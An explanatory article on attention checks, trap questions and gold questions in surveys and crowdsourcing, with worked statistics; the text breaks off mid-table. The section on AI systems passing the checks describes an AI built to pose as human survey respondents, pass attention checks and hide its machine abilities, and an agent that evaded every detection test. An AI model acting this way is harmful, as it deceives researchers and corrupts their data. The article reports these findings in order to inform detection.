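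At New York University, 213 people answered two questions known to be sensitive to small changes in wording. One asked how much they would pay for a soda that a friend would bring them on the beach. Half were told the soda came from a fancy resort, and the rest that it came from a run-down grocery store. They then took an attention check, and 46% failed it.

In the full sample, where the soda was sold had no detectable effect on the price people offered. Those who passed the check offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05, a difference that could be due to chance because their prices varied so widely, with about 7.5 times the variance of the prices from those who passed.

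This explains the gain in statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. Including the people who failed roughly quadruples the variance, so a researcher would need about four times as many participants to detect the same $1 difference. If these people also ignored where the soda came from, the average difference would shrink by almost half and the researcher would need about 14 times as many. In that case, excluding them would cut the number to recruit about sevenfold, even after accounting for the 46% of recruits whose data would be discarded.

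That is a best case. Oppenheimer and colleagues found no significant difference in how the two groups reacted to the place, so some who failed may have noticed it. The gain was also smaller on the second question, which asked whether people would go to a football match in freezing weather with a ticket they had either paid for or got free.

People who skip instructions might also not care where a soda comes from. To test this, the researchers put the check first for another 144 participants and made anyone who failed try again. Fifty people failed, and 35 of them passed on the second attempt. These 50 then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, similar to the offers from people who passed the first time. Their preferences seem to have been ordinary once they read the question. The experiment had no comparison group that failed and continued without a second attempt,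 so the evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments.

### Why one check is too few

Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014), in *Separating the Shirkers from the Workers?*, argue that attention is a matter of degree and that researchers should measure it with several checks. Suppose a respondent skims 30% of the questions and fails any check they skim. They will pass a single check 70% of the time, but all three of three checks only 34% of the time.

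As with dominance tests, adding more checks increases the number of careful people who fail at least one, so a count of failures is more useful than a rule that excludes anyone who fails once. Berinsky and colleagues also found that passing was related to characteristics such as age, race and education, so excluding people who fail changes whose opinions the survey measures. They recommend showing results at different levels of attention.

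Passing an attention check is weak evidence that a person answered the other questions carefully, and AI systems can pass checks too. Kay (2025) gave people 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, and on the recruitment platforms Connect and Prolific they did for most pairs. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they tended to agree with both in over 96% of pairs. Screening with common attention checks did not solve the problem.

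### Reasoned failures and refusals

Curran and Hauser (2019) asked people in two samples to talk aloud as they answered bogus items and similar questions. Some gave valid reasons for answers that a researcher would have marked as careless. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, of the survey company CloudResearch, give two examples. One person agreed with the leprechaun statement because they were paid every two weeks, though not by leprechauns. Another did not know what "parabanjology" was but thought it sounded interesting and didn't want to rule it out.

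Such reasons came up only occasionally in Curran and Hauser's study, and much more often for some items than for others. Items that researchers had developed specifically to detect carelessness worked better than ones made up for a single survey. Researchers can therefore reduce the problem by asking people to explain their answers when testing items.

Rosenzweig and colleagues recommend instructed-response items instead, because an instruction to select "strongly agree" is hard to interpret in more than one way. But people can understand such an instruction and refuse to follow it. *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* (Silber, Roßmann and Gummer, 2022) reports two web surveys in which some respondents found attention checks controlling or annoying. Of those who failed the check, 61% seemed to have done so deliberately. If 20% of a sample failed and the same proportion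 applied, about 12% of the sample would have refused the instruction and 8% would have missed it. More people passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check.

Others may not realise that the instruction is serious. *Instructed Response Item Attention Checks in Mixed-mode Questionnaires* (2024) found a failure rate of 24.5% among people in a German panel who answered online and 44.9% among those who answered by post. The postal respondents who failed did not give worse answers elsewhere, and the researchers suspect that many were unfamiliar with attention checks. Someone filling in a paper form may reasonably see no point in ticking a box that doesn't reflect their opinion.

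The people who failed did not answer at random, so these failures are not lapses, and doubling the failure rate would not give a lapse rate. Even for random clickers, doubling would be wrong if the item had seven options, because a random click would then be right one time in seven rather than half the time.

### Which checks separate strong effects from weak ones

Researchers can also use an experiment to judge an attention check. If the check identifies people who did not read the material, the experimental treatment should have less effect on those who fail it. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) compared treatment effects between respondents who passed and the 40% who failed, across 66 online studies with 194,433 respondents. The studies came from a project in which four laboratories repeatedly tested newly discovered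 effects.

On the researchers' scale, the average treatment effect was 0.06 among people who passed the check and 0.02 among those who failed. People who had not read the material should show no effect. If everyone else who failed had read it and reacted normally, about a third of those who failed had read it.

The type of check mattered a great deal:

| Type of check | What it asked | Extra treatment effect among those who passed |
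|---|---|---|
| Manipulation check | Which version of the scenario the person had read | 0.08 |
| Blunt instructed item | To select "slightly disagree" | 0.04 |
| Seriousness check | Whether the researchers should use the person's data | 0.02 (could be chance) |
| Subtle instructed item | To follow an instruction hidden in a long text about everyday activities | 0.00 |

The subtle item resembles the 2009 check, yet it did not separate strong effects from weak ones. This may be because people often skip long instructions for a question that looks easy, even if they read the rest of the survey. *Attention checks and how to use them*, a review of the research, also advises against long checks of this kind. The comparison between types of check is imperfect because the studies that used them also tested different effects.

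Excluding people who failed the checks had little benefit overall. The average effect rose from 0.05 to 0.06, and the number of studies with a significant effect stayed at 57. With 40% fewer people, the margin of error grows by about 29% if answers vary as much as before, which more than cancels the larger effect. The sevenfold saving in the soda experiment depended on the wildly varying prices given by people who failed.

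### How careless answers inflate rare opinions

In an experiment, careless answers mostly hide an effect. In a poll about a rare opinion, they can create one. Suppose 1% of people hold an extreme view, and 8% of 1,000 respondents choose "yes" or "no" at random:

| Respondents | Number | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at random | 80 | 40 |
| Answer truthfully | 920 | about 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 49 |

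The random "yes" answers amount to 4% of the sample, so the poll reports 4.9% support instead of the true 1%. About four in five apparent supporters were clicking at random, so a profile of the supporters would mostly describe the random clickers. The same clickers would barely change the estimate for a common opinion. If the true rate were 40%, the poll would report 40.8%.

A bogus question can help to correct the estimate. It works like a blank trial in a detection experiment, because the honest answer is always "no". If 4% say "yes" to it, doubling this figure gives a lapse rate, λ, of 8%. The share of truthful respondents who hold the opinion is then

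true rate = (observed rate − λ/2)/(1 − λ) = (0.0492 − 0.04)/0.92 = 0.01

The correction is very sensitive to λ. Estimating λ at 6% instead of 8% doubles the corrected rate to 2%, and estimating it at 10% pushes the rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. The formula also assumes that careless people are as likely to say "yes" to the bogus question as to the real one, and that they choose "yes" half the time.

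### Support for political violence

In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) applied this argument to surveys that had put support for such violence at between 8% and 40%. One question asked how far people thought violence by their own party was justified. It had five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers had counted every answer except "not at all" as support. A person who answers at random therefore counts as a supporter 80% of the time.

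In the first study of a 2021 draft by Westwood and colleagues, 31% of respondents failed a test of engagement. The draft considers an extreme case in which all of those people answered at random and nobody supported violence. If 80% of random answers counted as support, the survey would still report 24.8% support (0.31 × 0.8). On a balanced scale with a neutral midpoint, only two of the five answers count as support, so the figure would be 12.4% (0.31 × 0.4). Westwood and colleagues used a balanced scale for this reason.

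The 31% is not a lapse rate, though, because someone can fail the engagement test and still have a considered view on whether the violence was justified. The test asked respondents to name the state where an incident in a short news story took place, which they could simply have forgotten. The draft describes those who failed as able to follow instructions but less likely to remember facts or evaluate questions carefully.

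Westwood and colleagues also asked about specific acts, such as assault or murder, because people may have different things in mind when a survey mentions "violence". *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*, an interview with Westwood, gives the main result as a median of 18.5% in earlier estimates and 2.9% in theirs. The gap is due to clearer questions, a different scale and less careless answering, so it cannot show how many of the earlier answers were mistakes. In the draft, the researchers also consider whether disengaged people really are more supportive of violence, and estimate that support in the whole sample is at most 6.3% under generous assumptions.

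Other surveys still report much higher figures. *Life events and change in support for political violence* describes a large survey in which 32.8% of Americans in 2022, and 25.3% in 2023, considered violence usually or always justified to advance at least one of several political objectives. Errors add up when a survey counts anyone who agrees at least once. If people mistakenly agreed 2% of the time on each of ten objectives, independently, 18% would agree at least once by mistake. *Expectations of and perceived need for civil war in the USA*, from the same survey series, acknowledges that inattentive or strategic answers could bias its estimates. But some people may accept violence for one of the survey's particular objectives while rejecting the acts that Westwood and colleagues described.

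### Submarines, space stations and false claims

In 2022, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested how often people make impossible or very unlikely claims in an opt-in survey, which people sign themselves up for, usually for a small reward. It asked them whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said they did, according to an article Pew published in 2024. An opinion that 12% of young adults endorse in such a survey might therefore have no real supporters among them.

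A larger Pew survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024 included four trap questions. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) reports that 6% said they used Fizzypress, an invented social media site, and 9% said they had received money from a government agency that closed in 1920. Eight percent claimed to have served on a rare type of icebreaker, and 10% to have visited the International Space Station.

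These differences change the corrected estimate. If 11% of the same sample endorsed a rare opinion, estimating the lapse rate from the Fizzypress question would give a true rate of 5.7%, while using the space station question would give 1.3%. We can't tell from the trap questions alone which lapse rate is closer to the rate of careless "yes" answers on the opinion question.

The false claims were concentrated in certain people. If they had been unrelated mistakes, about 29% of respondents would have made at least one, but only 18% did. A habit of saying "yes" explains the bogus respondents' answers better than random answering does. Before any screening, 7% of the sample answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions. Someone who answers at random does this about 15% of the time, so nearly half the sample would have to be answering at random to produce the 7%.

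Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced this 7% to 1%. Part of that drop is automatic, because the trap questions also screen out people who say "yes" a lot, and someone who says "no" to everything will pass all four. A more independent test is whether people favour whichever answer appears first. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the top of the list raised its share by an average of 7 percentage points before screening and 3 points afterwards, so bogus answers had evidently caused some of this effect.

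Yet screening made the estimate of the 2024 presidential vote worse. Donald Trump beat Kamala Harris by about two points, and the unscreened survey showed them tied. After Pew removed the people who failed the trap questions, Harris led by three. The remaining respondents leaned too far towards Harris, and the bogus respondents had offset this by claiming to have voted for Trump. Those who said "yes" to ten or more questions favoured Trump by 30 points, even though the survey varied which candidate appeared first. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, similar respondents favoured Joe Biden by 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many of them choose the winner.

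Pew also tried keeping only people whose name and address matched a record of registered voters. This removed 64% of the sample and increased the share who said "yes" to ten or more questions from 7% to 12%. Just over half of respondents had declined to give their details, and only 3% of them said "yes" that often, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Most of those who declined had apparently understood the request and decided against it, like people who refuse to follow an instructed-response item.

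### Dropping people after an experimental treatment

Excluding people who fail a check creates a further problem when the check comes after a randomly assigned treatment, as Westwood and colleagues' engagement test did, because the treatment may affect who passes.

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns people to read a short or a long story about a flood. The researcher then asks a factual question about the story as an attention check, followed by whether the government should spend more on flood defences. The length of the story doesn't affect anyone's opinion. Half the participants follow the news closely. They pass the check after either story, and 60% of them want more spending. The other half pass only after the short story, and 20% of them want more spending.

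| Support for more spending | Short story | Long story |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 40% | 40% |
| Only people who passed | 40% | 60% |

Dropping the people who failed the check produces an apparent 20-point effect where none exists. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but the exclusions then removed the less interested people from only one of them.

*A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that this practice can cause serious bias, and derives limits on the effect among people who would pass the check whichever treatment they received. In the flood example, suppose the researcher assumes that anyone who passes after the long story would also pass after the short one. These people make up half of the short-story group, but the researcher can't tell which half. Since 40% of the whole short-story group wants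 more spending, support in that half could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Support is 60% among those who passed after the long story, so the effect of the longer story could be anywhere from a 20-point drop to a 60-point rise. Such limits are valid but often too wide to be useful.

The danger is greatest for manipulation checks, because they ask about the treatment itself and one version may be easier to remember than another. Manipulation checks also best separated strong effects from weak ones in Lundmark and colleagues' comparison. All the checks in that comparison came after the treatment, so selection could explain some of the larger effects among people who passed. The check in the soda experiment also came after the treatment, but changing a few words about where a drink came from is unlikely to have affected who read a later page about sports.

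Researchers can instead measure attention before the treatment. *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias* proposes a mock vignette, a short passage similar to the ones in the experiment. Everyone reads it first and answers factual questions about it. The treatment comes later, so it can't affect who passes the check, and researchers can compare treatment groups among attentive respondents without that source of bias. The result still describes only attentive respondents, and an early check may change how people read what follows.

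Researchers can also make people who fail an early check try again, as Oppenheimer and colleagues did, which keeps them in the sample. Alternatively, they can keep everyone and accept a smaller estimate. If 20% of participants ignore the text and reading it shifts the opinion of the rest by 10 points, the average shift is 8 points. That figure understates the effect of reading the text but correctly estimates the effect of showing it to the whole sample.

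## Gold questions in crowdsourcing

On a crowdsourcing platform, a requester splits a large job into thousands of small tasks and pays people online to do them. A worker might judge whether a web page is relevant to a search, or whether a photo contains a bird. Requesters can't watch the work, and anyone paid by the task earns more by rushing. Many requesters therefore mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know. Workers who fail them can lose their pay and access to future jobs, so accurate scoring matters to workers as well as requesters.

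### Quizzes, hidden questions and thresholds

*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of Figure Eight, formerly CrowdFlower. Workers start with a quiz of ten gold questions. Each later page contains nine ordinary tasks and one gold question. Workers count as trusted if they have answered at least four gold questions and got at least 70% right.

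Le, Edmonds and colleagues studied a similar system in 2010. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues report in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that its workers had to pass a training phase and then saw about one gold question for every four questions. The gold questions were "visible", meaning that workers got feedback on their answers. The system warned workers with low accuracy to reread the instructions before blocking them.

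In 2011, Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues described what makes a good set of gold questions. Each question should have an objective answer and resemble the ordinary tasks. Workers should rarely see the same question twice, and the correct answers should be spread evenly over the options. The set should also be small, because experts have to write the answers and workers have to be paid for labels that add nothing to the dataset. This conflicts with most of the other aims, so Oleson and colleagues proposed generating more gold questions automatically from a few handmade ones.

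Gold questions can also train workers if they come with feedback. Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers to draw boxes around faces in photos containing up to 14 faces. They tried five ways of improving the work, including bonuses, higher pay for photos with more faces and splitting up the task. Only gold questions with feedback helped, and the best version made the boxes about 7% more accurate. If feedback improves the work, a worker's score from the start of a job may be out of date by the end.

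Their workers also became less accurate as the number of faces rose. A requester who used photos of two people as gold questions would overestimate how well the same workers handle photos of crowds.

### A score of 18 out of 20

Even when gold questions are as hard as the ordinary tasks, a short test gives only a rough estimate of one worker's accuracy. If a worker gets 18 out of 20 right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. A worker at the bottom of that range, who gets almost a third of the ordinary tasks wrong, has about a 1 in 40 chance of scoring 18 or better.

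Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran (2013), in *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*, argue that requesters should calculate such intervals before dismissing anyone. A worker who makes one error in three tasks has the same error rate as one who makes ten in 30, but the first may just have been unlucky. The interval formula they use gives a similar range, 70% to 97%, for 18 correct answers out of 20. A requester would need about 140 gold questions to measure an accuracy of 90% to within five percentage points.

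Short tests with a fixed pass mark fail many accurate workers and pass many who guess. If the pass mark on a ten-question quiz is 70%, a worker with a true accuracy of 80% will fail about 12% of the time. On yes-or-no questions, someone who clicks at random will pass about 17% of the time.

### How many control questions to use

Every gold question takes the place of an ordinary task. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out the best balance between the two for numerical estimates, such as the price of a product. In their simplest model, a worker's estimate is the sum of the true value, a bias that is the same on every item, and random error. A worker who underestimates every price by a fifth, for example, has a constant bias once the prices are converted to logarithms.

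Their two-stage method first measures each worker's average error on the control questions. It then subtracts this bias from the worker's other estimates and averages the results for each item. If each worker answers k control questions and r workers estimate each ordinary item, the expected squared error is

(σ²/r) · (1 + 1/k)

where σ² is the variance of the random errors. More control questions make the second factor smaller, but they also leave fewer answers for the ordinary items, which reduces r. If each worker answers 100 questions in total, the formula gives these results:

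| Control questions out of 100 | Squared error, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 1.67 |

The best number of gold questions is roughly the square root of the total number of questions, so about 10 out of 100 or 20 out of 400. The exact choice matters little, since anything from 4 to 20 out of 100 works nearly as well. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the requester has more to learn about each one, and the best number out of 100 rises to about 15.

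The joint method estimates the workers' biases and the true values together, using every answer. If one worker's guesses are always $5 below another's on the same items, the requester can see that difference without knowing any of the prices. The requester then needs control questions mainly to find out how far off the whole group is. The best number of control questions is about ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of questions per worker and n is the number of ordinary items. With 100 questions per worker, that means about five for 400 items and one for 10,000. The result assumes that the requester assigns items at random and has as many workers as items.

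Liu, Steyvers and Ihler tested these rules on 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 household items and 386 people's predictions of the margins of 245 American football games. The predicted numbers of control questions were close to the best numbers for the football data. The best numbers for the price data were somewhat higher than predicted, but using the predicted numbers did little harm.

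The joint method is riskier when its model is wrong. In one simulation, workers had biases but the model assumed they had none. The joint method then needed almost half of all questions to be control questions, and still did worse than the two-stage method.

These rules apply to combining estimates, where mistakes in scoring individual workers partly cancel out, and not to excluding workers. Nine control questions may be ideal for correcting a hundred price estimates, but they are far too few to show whether a particular worker is careless.

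### Error rates without an answer key

The joint method relies on the fact that workers' answers to the same items contain information about their errors. The same is true when workers choose between categories. Suppose three workers answer the same yes-or-no questions and make errors independently, with error rates e₁, e₂ and e₃. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = e₁e₂ + (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)

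If the error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the first and second workers agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Joglekar and colleagues show how to work backwards from these three figures. The first worker's error rate is

e₁ = 0.5 − √[(0.74 − 0.5)(0.66 − 0.5) / (2 × (0.62 − 0.5))] = 0.10

The calculation doesn't require knowing any of the correct answers, but it assumes that every worker is right more than half the time. Otherwise, it couldn't distinguish three workers with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% from three with error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%, because both groups would agree equally often.

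Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979, for reconciling patient histories taken by several doctors. It describes each worker with a table of how often they choose each label for items of each true category. The method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority vote on each item, and uses them to estimate these tables. It then uses the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to informative workers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

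Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overrules the majority. Suppose that a word has two senses, and sense 1 is correct in 20% of sentences. Three annotators label one sentence:

| Annotator | Chooses sense 1 when it is correct | Chooses sense 1 when sense 2 is correct | Label for this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Sense 1 |
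| Second | 65% | 30% | Sense 1 |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Sense 2 |

To compare the two senses, multiply how common each one is by the probability that the annotators would give these labels if it were correct:

Sense 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Sense 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of sense 1 is therefore 0.00975/(0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although two of the three annotators chose it. The third annotator rarely misses sense 1, and the other two often choose it by mistake.

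Passonneau and Carpenter applied the method to crowdsourced labels for 45 words, with up to 25 annotators per sentence. It assigned high-confidence labels to most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. Crowdsourcing the labels cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

### Shared mistakes and minority views

Comparing workers with one another can't reveal a mistake they all make. In the price data, for example, all the students tended to guess too low, and it would have taken a few gold questions to uncover the error. Joglekar and colleagues also found that workers in their datasets tended to make mistakes on the same hard tasks, which violates the assumption that errors are independent. Workers who share a misunderstanding agree with one another, so they look more accurate than they are.

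The opposite problem arises when a worker disagrees with the others for a good reason. The Dawid–Skene method assumes that each item has one correct answer. Suppose five annotators compare long and short AI answers, and four always prefer the long one while the fifth always prefers the short one. The method will mark the long answer as correct every time and the fifth annotator as always wrong. It will then count the fifth annotator's vote for one answer as evidence for the other. Passonneau and Carpenter describe this as the correct treatment of an "adversarial" annotator, who deliberately gives wrong answers, but it also reverses the votes of someone who sincerely prefers short answers.

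Repeated items would not show that the fifth annotator isn't an adversary, because an adversary can be just as consistent. Gold questions that don't depend on taste, such as pairs with one scrambled answer, could show that this annotator is reading and trying to choose the better answer. But a requester who uses the majority's favourites as gold answers will repeat the method's mistake.

### Accuracy that depends on the correct answer

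A single accuracy score can also rank a careless worker above a careful one when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose workers rate films as suitable for all ages or for adults only, and 95% of the films are suitable for all ages. A careful worker who gets 90% of each kind right scores 90%. Another worker ticks "all ages" every time without looking and scores 95%.

| | Careful worker | Always ticks "all ages" |
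|---|---|---|
| Correct on all-ages films | 90% | 100% |
| Correct on adults-only films | 90% | 0% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 95% |
| Accuracy on gold questions split evenly between the two kinds | 90% | 50% |

If the gold questions are a random sample of the films, a worker who never looks at them scores higher than a careful one. Comparing workers with one another doesn't solve this, because two workers who never look agree on every film, while two careful workers agree on only 82%.

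The table of confusions shows the difference between the two workers. When the careful worker ticks "adults only", the probability that the film is for adults only rises from 5% to 32%. If a second careful worker independently ticks the same label, it rises to 81%. The other worker gives every film the same label, so that label leaves the probability at 5%, and the Dawid–Skene method gives it no weight.

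Real workers show a milder form of this pattern. Burrell and Schoenebeck, in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, examined seven crowdsourcing datasets with two possible labels and known answers. They tested the common assumption that a given worker is equally likely to be right on every task. For each worker, they calculated the gap in accuracy between the two categories. They then shuffled the categories among the tasks 999 times to see how large a gap would arise by chance.

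In every dataset, the typical gap was larger than chance would explain. For photos that might contain a certain kind of bird, the median gap was 41 percentage points, compared with about 6 in the shuffled data. For sentences from film reviews, which workers labelled positive or negative, it was 6.5 points, compared with about 5. Workers who lapse and then guess evenly between the labels would err equally often on both categories. So in most of these datasets, either workers guessed unevenly or many of their errors were not lapses.

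Differences in difficulty within a category also mattered, though less consistently. The Dawid–Skene model fitted three of the datasets best, while a model that also gave each task its own difficulty fitted the other four best. Burrell and Schoenebeck conclude that requesters should test for such differences in a new kind of task instead of assuming them. All seven datasets used questions with accepted correct answers, so the results don't show how people err when they judge by taste.

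A score on gold questions therefore applies to the real job only if both have the same mix of correct answers. A worker who is right about 95% of photos without the bird and 55% of those with it would score 75% on an evenly split set of gold questions, but 91% on a job where a tenth of the photos contain the bird. A requester can correct for this by measuring the two rates separately and weighting them by how common each category is in the job.

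However, an even split can show workers when to be careful. If a job has 90 ordinary films and ten gold questions, five of them adults-only, more than half of the adults-only films will be gold questions, and a worker may notice this.

### When workers can recognise gold questions

Checco and colleagues identified a more general weakness in 2018 and expanded on it in their 2020 article. Gold questions are expensive to write, so a job contains far fewer of them than ordinary tasks, and the platform has to show each one to many workers. Workers who compared the questions they had seen could therefore identify the gold questions by how often they came up, however well they were disguised.

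Checco and colleagues simulated the effect of this on quality control, using logs from two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that every worker shared information and answered carefully only when a question was probably gold. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the 70% threshold. In one job, the simulated workers eventually needed as little as a fifth of the original time, and in the other about half. A high score on the gold questions would then be almost useless for judging the ordinary answers. If only a tenth of the workers shared information, though, they would save hardly any time.

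The simulations assumed that workers would neglect everything else. Checco and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment with 244 people, who decided whether customer reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. Each page had five questions, one of them gold. The control group saw no markings, a second group saw every gold question marked, and a third group saw unreliable markings that missed a third of the gold questions.

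Workers with perfect markings spent more time on the gold questions and less on the others, but about the same time overall. Their accuracy on the unmarked questions was 89%, compared with 66% in the control group. This difference was not statistically significant over the whole experiment, but it was significant after the first three pages (92% against 64%), when workers had had time to test the markings. The unreliable markings had no detectable effect on overall time or accuracy.

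Checco and colleagues suggest that workers found the task less stressful when they knew which questions were checks. The comparison may overstate the benefit of the markings, because workers in an earlier pilot averaged about 90% on the ordinary questions without them. The control group's 66% was therefore unusually low. The workers also knew that the requester had supplied the markings and may have suspected that their other answers were being watched. Still, the experiment gives no sign that recognising gold questions made these workers neglect the rest.

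Requesters can make gold questions harder to recognize by writing more of them, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add about 54% to the cost of one of these jobs. Generating a new gold question for each worker would be better, if the requester can make the questions different enough.

### AI systems that pass the checks

An AI system can pass control items without recognising them by answering every question well. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built one that completes whole surveys. Westwood gave the system a new identity for each survey, including an age, income, education and home state. The system kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent.

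Westwood tested the AI system 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, so the trap questions that Pew used would probably not catch it. Some researchers try to expose AI by setting tasks that are easy for a machine and hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. The system declined 97.7% of these tasks, in line with its instructions to imitate human limitations.

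A program that makes almost no errors on control items would have an estimated lapse rate close to zero, even though its answers to the ordinary questions aren't anyone's opinions. The lapse formula assumes that whoever passes the easy items is a person reporting a preference, and control items of this kind can't test that assumption.

The study shows what such a system can do, but not how many are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining on a platform that checks identities and tracks accounts over time. One of them, Andrew Gordon, works for the survey platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. Gordon told Retraction Watch, for *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

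In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (October 2026), Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. Five tests caught many of the agents and hardly any of the people, but an ordinary attention check was not one of the five. The most effective test looked at how respondents typed, and others used instructions that only software could read.

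The researchers then gave the survey to people recruited through seven online platforms and counted everyone who failed at least one of the five tests. The failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% for the people tested in person. Not every respondent who failed was necessarily an AI agent, since people working unsupervised may paste text or look up answers. An Association for Psychological Science article, *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, describes earlier research in which apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

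The suspected AI answers affected the results. Respondents who failed the tests rated the use of AI in surveys as much more ethical than those who passed did. Ratings from the Mechanical Turk sample were well above those from the in-person group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers removed everyone who had failed.

One AI agent went undetected by every test it faced, though its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1. Cheaper models would weaken the protection that this cost provides, which is one reason to keep changing the tests.

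### Detecting copied labels

People can also do part of a task themselves and leave the rest to AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third of whom had used AI to help with written answers. Researchers can look for signs of AI in writing or typing, but they have neither to check when a worker copies an AI's label by clicking an option.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) look for labels copied from an AI in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* by measuring agreement between workers that such copying would not explain. The requester first has an AI label the items. Then, among items that the AI labeled the same way, the method compares how often two workers agree on the same item with how often their answers match on two different items. The worker's score is the first rate minus the second.

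For example, suppose an AI labelled 100 online comments toxic, and two careful workers both judge the same 30 harmless. They agree on every comment. One worker's answer on a random comment matches the other's answer on a different comment about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The score is the difference between these two rates, 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Two workers who copied the AI would call every comment toxic, so they would match 100% of the time in both comparisons and score zero. The film rater who always ticks "all ages" would also score zero.

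The researchers tested the method on three sets of labels for online comments and one set of preferences between AI answers. They replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the commonest label. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheat, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

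| Type of label | Dawid–Skene | Method that allows for AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferences between AI answers | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The advantage is greatest for preferences. Workers who copy the same AI agree with one another, so the Dawid–Skene method can rate them as reliable. That method often did better, however, when all the cheats answered at random or favoured one label.

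These figures come from simulated cheats and models that are now old. The researchers also had to treat all the original workers as honest, though some may not have been. The method works when people agree with one another about things the AI gets wrong. In the tests, this held when the requester and the cheats used the same model, but not reliably when they used different ones. Someone who does the work carefully and then blends their own answers with the AI's could also escape detection.

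A low score doesn't prove that a worker cheated. An honest worker who agrees with the AI on every item will score zero. A worker who always prefers the shorter answer may score no higher, because the method rewards only disagreements with the AI's labels that other workers share.

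## Experiments on whether control items change people's answers

To test for reactivity, researchers randomly assign people to see a control item before the ordinary questions, after them, or not at all, and compare the groups' answers to the ordinary questions. Because the groups are otherwise alike, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the control item.

Putting the control item last for the comparison group, rather than leaving it out, lets the researcher exclude people who fail it from both groups.

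### Trick questions and reasoning puzzles

*Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments that Hauser and Schwarz published in 2015. In one, participants took an instructional manipulation check, a kind of trick question, either before or after the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test is a set of short maths problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. For example, if five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is five minutes.

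Participants did better on the test if they had taken the check first. In the other experiment, taking the check first also improved answers to probability problems. Taking the check apparently made participants distrust the obvious answer. That helps a researcher who wants to know how well people can reason, but misleads one who wants to know how they reason when nobody is testing their attention.

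### Opinions and self-descriptions

In the 2016 study, Hauser and colleagues looked for the same effect on ordinary survey questions. They ran two surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk with the check either first or last, and analysed answers from the 1,116 people who passed it, about 93% of the total. The surveys contained 12 small experiments on known effects of wording and layout. Some of these effects arise when people take shortcuts, such as choosing the first reasonable answer on a list, and others when people read meaning into details such as the range of a scale. If the check made people more careful, it should have weakened the effects caused by shortcuts.

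Two of the 12 effects did not appear even when the check came last, which left ten usable tests. Nine showed no detectable change when the check came first. These are some of the results:

| Question | Effect when the check came last | Change when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government ensure adequate housing? | 49% said yes when that answer was listed first, 36% when it was last | None detected |
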